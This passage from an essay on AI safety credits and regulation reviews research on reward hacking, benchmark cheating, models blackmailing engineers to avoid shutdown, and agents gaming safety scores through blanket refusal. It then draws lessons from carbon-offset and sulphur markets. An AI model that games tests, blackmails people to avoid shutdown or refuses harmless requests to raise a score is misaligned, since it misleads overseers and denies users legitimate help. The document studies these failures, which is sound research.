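One of the questions was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten answers to choose from, the winner was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 answers, the winner was a description of a tornado, which had almost four times the sponge's proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000 answers, the winner was a pothole, which had a slightly better gold score than the sponge. Results for single questions are erratic, but the average over many questions follows a smooth curve.

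To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues needed a measure of optimisation pressure. They used d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimised answers have moved from those the original model would give. For best-of-n sampling, d depends only on the number of answers:

d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

If R is the gain in gold score, the formulas that fitted best were

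R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and

R = d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning.

α represents the early gains and β the losses that build up under optimisation pressure. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, this is at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). For reinforcement learning, it is where ln d = α/β − 1, and the gain is βd.

The table shows results from the best-of-n formula with α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, values chosen only for illustration. The proxy score is assumed to equal d because proxy scores in the experiment eventually grew roughly in line with d.

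| Answers to choose from | Proxy score | True gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.65 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.53 |

The true gain peaks at d = 2, or about 147 answers. From there to 60,000 answers, the proxy score rises by more than half while the true gain falls by a third. At 24 million answers, the proxy score would be 4 and the true gain would be back to zero.

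Past the peak, the true gain falls at different rates under the two kinds of optimisation. Whatever the values of α and β, at twice the distance of the peak the best-of-n formula gives a true gain of zero, while the reinforcement learning formula gives 61 percent of the peak gain. Reinforcement learning also had to move the model much further to reach its peak. A regulator therefore can't apply a safe distance measured for one method to another.

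Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it still fit when they checked it on searches of up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable because its slope becomes infinite at very small distances, so it cannot be right there.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimisation. Training on more comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. Making the optimised language model larger did not bring the peak noticeably closer, but the experiment covered only two sizes. A penalty for diverging from the original model worked no better than stopping training early.

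Gao and colleagues mainly blamed the decline on extremal failure, meaning that optimisation produced answers unlike any the proxy had learned from. Random error alone can't explain the decline, because normally distributed errors unrelated to quality would only have slowed the rise in the gold score. They thought their models, which date from the GPT-3 era, were too weak to game the proxy deliberately, and warned that the formulas might not hold for models that could.

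The reinforcement learning formula also suggests that retraining the proxy on fresh judgments along the way would help. Covering the same distance in k rounds instead of one adds βd ln k to the true gain. At the distance where the gain would otherwise peak, two rounds would raise it by 69 percent and three by 110 percent. This assumes that each new proxy is as good as the last and that the distances add up, so the improvement can't continue indefinitely. A regulator could do the equivalent by replacing the audit questions before developers have trained on them for too long.

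### More data and harder hidden tests

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026). They repeated the design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain rose roughly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons.

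This growth is very slow. If the peak were exactly proportional to √(ln M), increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 comparisons to 300,000, would raise it by 40 percent. Doubling the data again would add less than 3 percent. The rule fitted well in every setting, even when random noise had reversed a third of the comparisons. For the smallest proxy, however, a plain logarithm fitted about equally well.

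Aouad and colleagues also derive how much optimisation pressure a given amount of data can support. In their theory, the KL divergence should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. For best-of-n sampling, their bounds imply that ten times as much data justifies searching through three to ten times as many answers. A regulator that spent ten times as much on expert judgments would then gain little protection against a developer whose computing budget was growing even faster.

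The gold standard in this experiment is itself a model, and Aouad and colleagues simulated the effect of training by reweighting a fixed set of answers. They have not yet tested the rule with human judgments or with a model that changes during training.

Software offers a more realistic trial because a program either works or doesn't. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave AI coding agents 30 tasks, ranging from a small program that reads data files to a complete operating system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each required feature separately. A hidden set checked the same features in combination. In a database task, for example, the visible tests covered joining tables and grouping results separately, while a hidden test might combine them in one query. The written instructions required everything in the hidden tests, and a reference program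 for each task passed both sets.

Every model could pass nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Anthropic's Claude Code agent scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden tests than on the visible ones, depending on how it searched for solutions. The gap grew with task size, from a worst case of 21 points when the reference program had fewer than 10,000 lines to 100 points when it had more than 25,000. Giving the agents more attempts didn't reliably close the gap, and in several settings the worst cases got worse.

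One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of the test inputs and their expected answers. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking, but part of it is probably ordinary bad engineering, such as features that work separately but fail to share data. Weaker models had larger gaps, which fits that explanation. Someone paying for the visible score would lose money either way, but a regulator would want to punish only the cheating.

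### When the score is a safety score

Anthropic ran a version of the held-back-measure test on its own safety training. In earlier experiments, Claude and other models had sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to stop this. The researchers measured misbehaviour with three test scenarios, in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22 percent of the time.

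Training the model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which an AI system behaves well lowered the rate only to 15 percent. When the examples also included the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3 percent. Nearly tripling the amount of this training lowered it to about 1 percent.

Separate automated audits, which looked for misbehaviour in other situations, found that training on scenarios like the test hadn't reduced it there. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 in this way before releasing it, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. A credit for a low blackmail rate would therefore have paid out in full for Sonnet 4.5, even though it misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

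Kutasov and colleagues then tried training data that was very different from the test. It consisted of conversations in which a person facing an ethical dilemma asks for advice, and the model answers carefully but takes no actions of its own. Training on these conversations matched the 1 percent result with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and produced the best overall result on the separate audit. In another experiment, they trained on stories about well-behaved AI systems and documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent.

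A regulator that saw only the trap scores could not have distinguished the model trained on traps from the one trained on advice, because both misbehaved about 1 percent of the time. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught reasons as well as actions. The quality of the answers also mattered. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution, the misbehaviour rate rose to 19 percent.

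These are one company's tests of its own models, and an automated audit is itself a proxy. The result is still a reason to keep some tests out of training. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on the test makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. Training against a monitor can likewise hide misbehaviour instead of removing it.

### AI agents against ten safety benchmarks

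Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, applied much more optimisation pressure. They chose ten failures that public tests already measure, including deception, flattery, and obeying hidden instructions in a document. For each failure, teams of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on a small open model for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour, saw its score, and tried again. The agents proposed 1,601 methods in all.

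The score was harder to game than an ordinary average because the agents couldn't get a high score by sacrificing one test to do well on the others. For each of three to five tests, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the new model had closed. A model that went from 40 to 70 out of 100 had closed half. They then took the geometric mean, which multiplies the results together before taking a root. If a method closed 90 percent of the gap on two tests and none on a third, its average would be 60 percent but its geometric mean would be zero.

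On this score, the best methods closed between 26 percent of the gap, for flattery, and 96 percent, for reward hacking. Chen and colleagues had several ways to check whether the gains were real:

- They rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.
- They kept one test for each failure entirely secret from the agents. The leading method beat the untrained model on all ten of these.
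- They ran Petri, an automated audit in which another AI model invents new scenarios and talks to the model for up to five turns. The selected methods improved on the untrained model in almost every case.
- They repeated the training on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains on the secret tests remained.

The researchers also used the secret test to decide which of the leading methods to audit. A method might win that comparison partly by luck, so they treated only the Petri audit as the final test. Similarly, if a regulator used a hidden measure to choose which developers to approve, that measure would no longer give unbiased results for the approved developers, and the regulator would need another one.

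A later version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), includes an experiment in which a team working on hidden instructions received a score from only one test. Its best method closed 71 percent of the gap on that test and 2 percent on another test of the same failure. On a third test, the model got worse by 12 percent of the gap.

Three more teams worked on jailbreaks, each using the score from a different public test. All three raised their own scores, but the average change on the tests they never saw was close to zero. A credit based on any one of these tests would have rewarded progress on that test alone. The main experiment seems to have turned out differently because it used several tests, though nobody knew beforehand how many would be enough.

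Some methods improved the jailbreak score by making the model refuse almost everything. On one test, methods that broke a rule against refusing harmless requests closed 80 percent of the gap, while methods that followed it closed 29 percent. The most extreme model answered 6 percent of harmless requests. Without the rule, the regulator would have paid the most for models that refused harmless requests, even though these were the least useful.

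*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* also compares positions on the agents' leaderboard with results from the Petri audit, where lower scores are safer.

| Position on the leaderboard | Audit score for deception | Audit score for hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Near the bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| A tenth of the way up | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
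| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Most of the improvement came from reaching the middle. The two measures might diverge beyond that point, in which case a regulator should stop paying there. But small models may have been close to the safest behaviour they could learn in half an hour, or the gains may continue too slowly to show up in so few comparisons. The researchers audited only four methods for each of two failures and leave the question open.

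In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This closed 65 percent of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full safety training. The agent was optimising the audit score itself in this trial, so the result is weaker evidence about whether the gains carry over to other situations. Chen and colleagues also haven't checked whether any of their gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks.

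A regulator could afford to copy this method. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, so a team of five working for 48 hours would cost about $1,000, plus the chips for training. Before launching a credit, a regulator could have several such teams try to raise the proposed score, then compare their results with a measure it had withheld from the agents.

### How often current models cheat

Chen and colleagues confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of the 1,601 cases, or 2.4 percent. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In other cases, agents copied a test's format into the training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. Only one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard.

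Much higher rates of cheating appear in ordinary coding tests. In a study for Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, Luo, Luu and colleagues (*Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, 2026) examined 3,810 successful attempts by AI agents. They used language models to judge whether each success was honest, and counted cheating only if the record showed how the agent cheated, that it did so knowingly, and that the cheating affected or was meant to affect the grade. The table gives their results for SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents make changes to real software.

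| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with confirmed cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 73% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 68% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0% |

The comparison covers only tasks that the models passed, and it counts a task if at least one success was dishonest. Usually the agent had found the correct solution in the project's stored history, which the testers had left accessible.

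Luo and colleagues do not treat the last drop in each company's figures as a success for safety training, because the test conditions varied and some of the newest models may have had no access to the stored solutions. They did rule out one other explanation, that models failed the tasks they stopped cheating on and those tasks then dropped out of the comparison. Even among the 36 tasks that both Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 passed, Fable 5 had cheated on 67 percent.

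How often a model cheats depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 68 percent of the SWE-Bench Pro tasks but 13 percent of those in Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work. According to Luo and colleagues, METR found that OpenAI's older o3 model cheated in 30.4 percent of attempts on one set of tasks and 0.7 percent on another, perhaps because it could see how the first set was scored. They also cite an audit by the coding company Cursor, in which Claude Opus 4.8 looked up the published solution in 57 percent of 731 attempts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested mostly older models and found rates from zero, for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, to 13.9 percent, for DeepSeek-R1-Zero.

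A cheating rate would therefore make a poor safety unit on its own, because a developer could lower it by choosing a test with fewer loopholes, without changing its model. The rates are more useful as a warning about capability scores. In one task, three models passed by downloading a description of the robot they were supposed to reconstruct. When Luo and colleagues blocked the internet and gave each model three new attempts, only one of the nine attempts succeeded.

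In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models which learn to exploit flaws in their training tasks can become misaligned more broadly. If that happens in commercial training, a credit tied to a flawed test could pay for false progress and, worse, give developers a reason to keep training on tasks that make their models less safe.

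### What a firm can do that a model cannot

In all these experiments, an AI system optimises against a fixed measure and has no one to lobby for a different one. A firm that stands to earn money from a credit can also lobby the regulator to change the measure. It might argue that the hardest questions are unfair, or ask for a different test that its own models do well on.

Firms also choose what to submit. Chen and colleagues could tell that an agent had rerun an unchanged method because they had a record of everything it did. A developer could hide its worst audit results, or train five models and submit only the most honest one while selling the others. It could also report a false number. The agents had no such option, because a separate evaluator scored every model, and monitors read their code and reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

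Firms may also game a measure less aggressively than an AI optimiser would. A company that sells a model to the public would lose customers if the model refused 94 percent of harmless requests, and the company's staff might object to training it on the test. Neither restraint applies to an agent told to raise a number, so a trial with agents could make a measure look worse than it would be in practice.

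On balance, a regulator learns more from a trial that the measure fails than from one it passes. If a few agents can raise the score in two days without a matching improvement in the hidden measure, developers can use the same agents with far more computing power. If the agents fail, the regulator learns only that the measure holds up against training. To test it against selection as well, the regulator could offer several outside teams a prize for the highest score and let them choose which models and results to submit. It would still learn little about lobbying, since few people would campaign to change the rules of a trial that ends in a month.

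## Issuing and trading the units: baselines, caps and exchange rates

Even if the honesty audit works in its trial, the regulator still has to decide how many credits a developer has earned, how many permits can exist, and how much one lab's safety can offset another lab's danger. A mistake in any of these can make the world less safe even when every test score is accurate. Governments have already made similar decisions in pollution markets, and researchers have checked many of the results.

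### Credits for work that would have happened anyway

Suppose Lab A creates 100 units of danger a year, which is its cap, and Lab B also creates 100 but has no cap. B earns one credit for each unit of danger it removes, and the regulator lets A exceed its cap by buying these credits. B installs better monitoring, which cuts its danger to 80 units, and sells A 20 credits. A then creates 120 units, so the total is still 200.

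This is harmless only if B installed the monitoring because of the credits. If B had already planned to install it, the total without credits would have been 180, so the scheme has added 20 units of danger. More generally, if labs use N credits and a share f of them is real, total danger rises by N × (1 − f).

A wasted subsidy doesn't have this effect. If a government had paid for B's monitoring out of taxes, it would have lost the money, but A would have stayed at 100. *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?* (Calel, Colmer and colleagues, 2025) draws the same distinction for carbon offsets, which are credits that let a polluter exceed its limit by paying for cuts elsewhere.

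### Wind farms, stoves and forests

The Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, created the largest offset programme, the Clean Development Mechanism. Industrialised countries could meet part of their emissions targets by buying credits from projects in developing countries, and the United Nations issued one credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide avoided. To qualify, the developer of a wind farm had to show that the farm would earn an acceptable return only with income from credits. The developer supplied the figures, and officials often had no way to verify them.

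Calel and colleagues tested whether Indian wind farms registered for credits would have gone ahead without them. They collected data on 1,346 farms from 1992 to 2013, of which 476 had registered, and compared farms built in the same state and year, so they did not need to estimate any farm's profit. If a credited farm was larger, windier and closer to the grid than one without credits, it was probably more profitable too. Since someone had built the worse farm without credits, the better one would very likely have gone ahead anyway. For example, a 91.8-megawatt farm at Jangi, in Gujarat, had credits. In the same year, a developer ten miles away completed a 7.5-megawatt farm without credits, on a less windy site three miles farther from a substation.

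By this test, 257 of the 476 credited farms didn't need the credits. These farms accounted for 52 percent of the credits that officials approved for Indian wind power, and the true share could be higher because the method finds only the obvious cases. If polluters used all of these farms' credits to emit more, they added 28 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, about what seven coal-fired power plants emit in a year. The other credited farms could in theory have offset those emissions by encouraging developers to build more wind power, but each of their credits would have had to represent a cut of 2.12 tonnes instead of one.

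Choosing Indian wind farms by lottery would have wasted fewer carbon credits on projects that would have been built anyway. Calel and colleagues suggest that the Indian authorities favoured the projects that did most for the country's development, often large farms in good locations. The UN board lacked the resources and the political freedom to reject them. A regulator that gave safety credits to the most impressive projects could make the same mistake, because those are the projects a lab has the most reason to fund itself.

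Other kinds of offset have done no better on average. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. The 972 million credits it could assess were about a fifth of all those issued worldwide, and 812 million of them probably did not represent real cuts in emissions.

| Type of project | Share of credits that were real | Main problem |
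|---|---|---|
| Wind power in China | No significant effect | Credited farms looked no less profitable than others |
| Forest management in the US | No significant effect | Owners who joined already cut less timber than the average used as the baseline |
| Efficient cookstoves | 11% | Surveys and laboratory ratings overstated how much fuel people saved |
| Destroying SF6, an industrial waste gas | 16% | Plants made more of the gas |
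| Preventing deforestation | 25% | Baselines predicted too much deforestation |
| Destroying HFC-23, another waste gas | 68% | Plants made more of the gas, but the increase was smaller |

The cookstove results suggest that metering use is a partial remedy. In one Indian trial, 40 percent of the households that received an efficient stove kept using the old one as well, and the new stoves had no significant effect on how much wood people burned. Projects that metered stove or fuel use directly had the lowest risk of claiming too many credits. But metering only measures what people do now, and a baseline also requires an estimate of what they would have done without the project.

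Forest projects show how much depends on who makes that estimate and when. *Learning lessons from over-crediting to ensure additionality in forest carbon credits* (Swinfield, Williams and colleagues, 2026) combined six independent evaluations of 44 projects. Thirty-six had reduced deforestation, but the projects together claimed 10.7 times as much benefit as the evaluations supported. Only about one credit in eleven was real, a worse result than Probst and colleagues found.

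Before it started, each project had predicted how much deforestation would happen without it, based on what had happened in a reference area. These areas tended to be easier to reach and less forested than the projects, so they faced more pressure from loggers and farmers. The evaluators' satellite maps detected more deforestation inside the projects than the projects had reported, although some people in the industry blamed the maps for missing deforestation. Swinfield and colleagues recommend that independent assessors issue credits only afterwards, by comparing each project with similar land that had no project.

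### Making waste in order to destroy it

A baseline can also make a company behave worse. *Has Joint Implementation reduced GHG emissions?* (Kollmuss, Schneider and Zhezherin, 2015) assesses the Kyoto Protocol's other offset programme, in which countries with emissions targets sold credits to one another. It includes Schneider and Kollmuss's analysis of four Russian plants that earned credits by burning SF6 and HFC-23 instead of releasing them.

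The treaty counted a tonne of SF6 as 23,900 tonnes of carbon dioxide. In mid-2011 a credit sold for more than €10, so burning one tonne of the gas could earn over €239,000, far more than it cost. The original rules included safeguards against making extra waste gas for the credits. In June 2011 the projects changed how they calculated their emission cuts and dropped the safeguards, and waste jumped that quarter. At one plant, waste SF6 rose from 2 percent of production to 16.9 percent, according to *Russian industry paid to increase emissions under UN carbon credits scheme* (Yeo, 2015).

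Schneider and Kollmuss estimate that the plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many, or 66 to 79 percent of those they earned without safeguards. The plants burned the extra gas, so making it did little direct harm. The harm came when buyers used the credits to emit more carbon dioxide at home.

Errors in baselines don't always raise the total number of credits issued. Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests* describes a study of HFC-23 plants in the Clean Development Mechanism. Some plants had raised their output while officials were setting the baseline and then received too many credits, but others received too few, so the errors may have cancelled out. A regulator can't rely on this happening when companies can influence their own baselines.

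The programme that covered the Russian plants required a country to cancel one of its own emission allowances for every credit it sold, so a false credit should have forced it to make real cuts elsewhere. But Russia and Ukraine had targets far above their actual emissions, so they had allowances to spare. Kollmuss and colleagues conclude that about three-quarters of the programme's credits were doubtful and may have added 600 million tonnes of emissions. An AI regulator could copy this safeguard by letting only labs with a cap of their own sell credits, but it would work only if the seller's cap was tight.

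### A baseline for safety research

To give a lab credit for its safety research, a regulator has to estimate how much the lab would have done anyway. The previous year's spending is easy to look up, but using it as the baseline rewards growth the lab had already planned, as the proposed tax credit does.

Using the industry average as the baseline would attract labs that already exceed it. Suppose the average lab spends 10 percent of its computing on safety. A lab that already spends 15 percent would earn credits without changing anything, like the American forest owners who already cut little timber. A lab that went from 3 to 8 percent would earn nothing, even though it had more than doubled its share. Using a lab's own forecast as the baseline would be worse, because before the scheme began the lab could announce plans to shrink its safety team, then earn credits for keeping it.

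The regulator could instead compare a model before and after safety training, but the developer would then profit from starting with a worse model, just as the Russian plants profited from making more gas. Cutting the rate of misbehaviour from 20 to 5 percent would earn credit for 15 percentage points, while cutting it from 50 to 5 percent would earn credit for 45, even though the finished models would be equally safe.

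The best forest evaluations compare each project with many similar plots of land. This is harder to do with leading AI labs, because there are only a few of them and they differ in many ways. The labs also affect one another. If one lab hires ten safety researchers from another, its count rises by ten while the industry's total stays the same.

For smaller projects, a regulator could use a lottery to measure additionality. Suppose it receives 200 proposals and gives credits to 100 of them at random. If 95 of the winners go ahead and 70 of the losers do too, then the credits caused about 25 of the 95 winning projects. The regulator could then issue about a quarter of a credit for each project in the next round. The method needs many separate projects, so it suits universities and small companies better than a large lab's overall strategy. It could also fail if applicants cancelled losing projects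 to make the credits look effective.

All these baselines are weak, so it is safer to use safety credits only as a subsidy. A foundation or government could buy them to reward research, but no lab could use them to justify a more dangerous model. If most of the credits turned out to be false, the buyers would have wasted money without adding any danger.

### Caps on sulphur and carbon

A cap on a measured quantity needs no estimate of what would have happened otherwise. The US Congress created a market in sulphur dioxide in 1990 to reduce acid rain. From 2000 it capped emissions from about 3,200 generating units at 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. Power companies received most of their allowances, each a permit to emit one ton, for free and could sell or save any they didn't use.

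Monitors measured SO2 emissions continuously, and a company paid a $2,000 fine for each ton it emitted without an allowance. At the 2004 auction, an allowance cost $273. Complying was therefore much cheaper than paying the fine, and nearly every company complied, according to *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still found full compliance in 2022 (*Progress Report*, 2023).

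Power plants' emissions fell from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, even though coal plants generated 25 percent more electricity. Railway deregulation, rather than the market, explains about a third of the early reductions, because it had made low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana cheaper to bring east. But Schmalensee and Stavins also report that trading cost at least 15 percent, and perhaps as much as 90 percent, less than telling each plant how to cut its emissions.

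More than 95 percent of the cap's benefit came from people breathing in fewer fine particles. Congress had expected the main benefit to be the recovery of lakes and forests, which was slow. Estimates put the total benefit at $59 billion to $116 billion a year, compared with costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion. This gap suggested that the cap should have been tighter, but the law didn't let the EPA change it in response to new evidence.

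In 2005 the EPA kept the existing allowances but required power plants in many eastern states to use three for each ton instead of one. Allowance prices rose above $1,200 in anticipation. In 2008 a court struck down the rule because the law required each state to prevent pollution that harmed its neighbours, and unlimited trading between states couldn't guarantee that. The price fell from $315 to $115 that day.

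Stricter limits on states and individual plants later left companies with almost no need for the national allowances. In 2025 one bidder bought 250,000 of them for a cent each, according to EPA's *2025 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2025). EPA's *2026 SO2 Allowance Auction* (2026) shows that the next year's auction received no bids. Emissions had fallen well below the cap when the price collapsed, so a low price doesn't necessarily mean that companies are polluting freely.

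In Europe, the price of carbon allowances collapsed because the cap was too high. The European Court of Auditors found that from 2005 to 2012, governments gave away almost all the allowances, and gave companies more than they needed to cover their emissions. According to Germany's federal audit office, the average price fell from €23.16 in 2008 to €7.32 in 2012. By then the surplus was about 2 billion allowances, enough to cover a year of emissions. The economic crisis had reduced demand, and the system had no way to reduce supply to match.

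Offsets made the surplus worse. Yeo reports that companies in the European market used more than 560 million credits from the programme that included the Russian plants. This may have undermined the market's target by 400 million tonnes. The cap was well measured, but it became less reliable because the market accepted credits with poor baselines.

The EU largely ended the excess allocation between 2013 and 2020, and the price rose from under €3 to about €25. It also set up a reserve that removes allowances from the market when there are too many. But the EU took more than a decade after the market's launch to reach a tight cap.

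A cap on AI computing could start out too loose in the same way. Suppose labs say they will need 150 units of computing and the regulator issues 130 permits. If they need only 100, the permits are worthless and the cap changes nothing. Better algorithms could also create a surplus by reducing the computing a lab needs. The regulator could auction permits with a minimum price and hold back any that don't sell. The American experience suggests that the original law should also give the regulator the power to tighten the cap later.

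### Choosing between a price and a quantity

A regulator can charge a fixed price for each unit instead of capping the quantity, and let companies decide how many to use. If the regulator knew exactly what cuts would cost, both methods could produce the same result. In 1974 the economist Martin Weitzman worked out which method does better when the regulator doesn't know the cost.

As companies cut more, each further cut usually costs them more and prevents less harm. Under Weitzman's rule, a cap is better than a price if the harm prevented by each further cut falls faster than its cost rises, and a price is better if the cost rises faster.

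Suppose a regulator wants labs to cut dangerous computing, and labs can cut any fraction of a unit. The regulator expects that once labs have cut q units, further cuts will cost q million dollars per unit. It values the harm that further cuts prevent at 40 − 3q million dollars per unit. The two amounts are equal at 10 units, so the regulator can either require a cut of 10 units or charge $10 million for each unit that labs don't cut.

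Then every unit turns out to cost $4 million more than expected. The best cut is now 9 units, but the cap still forces labs to cut 10, which wastes $2 million. Under the charge, labs stop at 6 units, because cutting more would cost them over $10 million a unit. The next 3 units would have been worth $18 million more to society than they cost.

If the cost changes three times as fast as the harm, instead of the other way round, the same error causes a loss of $2 million under the cap but about $0.2 million under the charge. In this simple model, the loss from a charge divided by the loss from a cap equals (b/c)², where b is how fast the harm prevented changes and c is how fast the cost changes. The formula assumes that both change at a steady rate and that the regulator's mistake adds the same amount to the cost of every unit. Uncertainty about the harm doesn't affect the choice unless it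 is linked to uncertainty about the cost.

A charge suits harms that add up gradually, such as bad advice from chatbots, where the thousandth case does about as much damage as the first. A cap suits a danger that rises sharply at a known point, but nobody knows where such a point might be for advanced AI. If it is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 units of computing, each extra unit in that range adds 1 percentage point to the chance of disaster. The expected harm then rises steadily, so a charge is the better choice under Weitzman's rule. This counts only average results, and a regulator especially worried about the worst case might still choose a cap.

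### When cheaper computing makes labs less safe

A charge on computing also affects how labs use it. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023) describe a model in which labs buy computing and divide it between safety and performance. A lab that performs better than its rivals is more likely to win a prize, but if a disaster happens at any lab, they all lose the prize and suffer further damage.

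In the model, a lab's performance is p = BXₚ^β, where Xₚ is the computing it uses for performance. Its odds of avoiding a disaster, which measure its safety, are s = AXₛ^α p^(−θ), where Xₛ is the computing it uses for safety. A and B represent how productive the lab is, and α and β represent how quickly more computing improves safety and performance, respectively. If θ is high, better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe.

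Doubling both kinds of computing multiplies the odds of safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α, β and θ are all 0.5, the odds improve by 19 percent. If θ is 1.5 instead, they fall by 16 percent, because the extra performance creates more danger than the extra safety work removes. So when all labs are alike, raising the price of computing makes disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β. Jensen and colleagues cite some evidence on how safety improves with computing, but a regulator would need values for future AI systems.

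They also consider subsidizing computing for a single lab. A very large subsidy makes disaster extremely unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the lab can focus on safety. This doesn't strictly hold if labs want advanced AI sooner for its own sake. A modest subsidy can be worse than none, because it may intensify the race without giving any lab a secure lead.

Subsidising the most careful lab works if rivals greatly underestimate how hard safety is and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster. But if the lab is careful because it expects to lose more from a disaster, its rivals may respond to the subsidy by neglecting safety to keep up. In many cases it would be better to subsidise a less careful lab, which could then afford to slow down. Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model for many sets of numbers, not by mathematical proof.

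These subsidies lower the price of computing for any purpose, because a lab can use the same chips for safety or performance. Christoph's risk weights would have a similar effect, since a weight of 0.5 halves the number of permits a lab needs. In the model, a discount of that size can help or harm even when the lab earned it honestly. Jensen and colleagues suggest studying contracts in which a lab commits to a level of safety in return for cheaper computing.

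### When two labs trade

Suppose Labs A and B are equally likely to cause a disaster. A reduces its risk and sells its credits to B, whose risk rises by the same number of percentage points. The effect on total risk depends on how the two labs' risks combine.

| How a disaster could happen | The labs before the trade | The labs after the trade | Chance of disaster before | Chance of disaster after |
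|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, independent accidents | 1% each | 0.5% and 1.5% | 1.99% | 1.99% |
| Large, independent accidents | 30% each | 10% and 50% | 51% | 55% |
| A hidden flaw in a safeguard both labs use | 1% each | 0.5% and 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
| An attacker picks the less secure model | 1% each | 0.5% and 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Only the winner of the race can cause one | 1% each | 0.5% and 1.5% | 1% | 1.2% |
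| A lab has a 10% risk if it uses more than 60 units of computing | 50 units each | 30 and 70 units | 0% | 10% |

Small, independent risks nearly add up, so labs can trade them point for point without harm. With larger risks, the same trade can raise the total risk. If labs A and B each start with a 30 percent risk and A cuts its risk to 10 percent, B can rise only to about 46 percent, not 50, without raising the chance that at least one of them causes a disaster. The regulator could solve this by having labs trade in units of −ln(1 − p), where p is a lab's chance of disaster. These units add up exactly if the risks are independent.

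No such formula helps when a shared flaw causes the disaster. In the table, any flaw serious enough to defeat A's version of the safeguard also defeats B's, so the total risk equals the risk at B, and improvements at A cannot reduce it. The same is true when an attacker can try both models and needs only one that will help. To address this, a regulator could set a minimum standard for every model and let labs trade only the safety they achieve above it.

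The fifth row uses one of the two ways of combining risks in Jensen and colleagues' model. Each lab has an even chance of winning before the trade. The trade is assumed to raise B's chance to 70 percent, which makes the more dangerous lab the likelier winner. The trade could instead lower the risk if a secure lead let B spend more on safety, so a regulator can't judge a trade just by adding up the labs' current scores.

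In the last row, total computing never exceeds 100 units, but the trade takes one lab past the dangerous point. A regulator that suspected that such a point existed could limit how many permits one lab may use, though this would also reduce the savings from trading.

The sulphur dioxide market had a milder version of this problem. A ton emitted upwind of a city does more damage than a ton emitted in an empty region, but one allowance covered a ton emitted anywhere. Trading didn't create serious local concentrations of pollution, but Schmalensee and Stavins cite research suggesting that exchange rates based on local damage could have done more good than a single price.

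A more accurate exchange rate isn't always enough to prevent gaming. The Kyoto Protocol weighted SF6 heavily because it warms the climate far more than carbon dioxide does, but this also made it very profitable to produce the gas and destroy it for credit. If an AI regulator decided that fixing one serious security flaw was worth as much as preventing 1,000 false answers, labs would have a reason to find such flaws, but also to leave some in early versions of their models and fix them later for credit.

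### Whether an imperfect price is better than none

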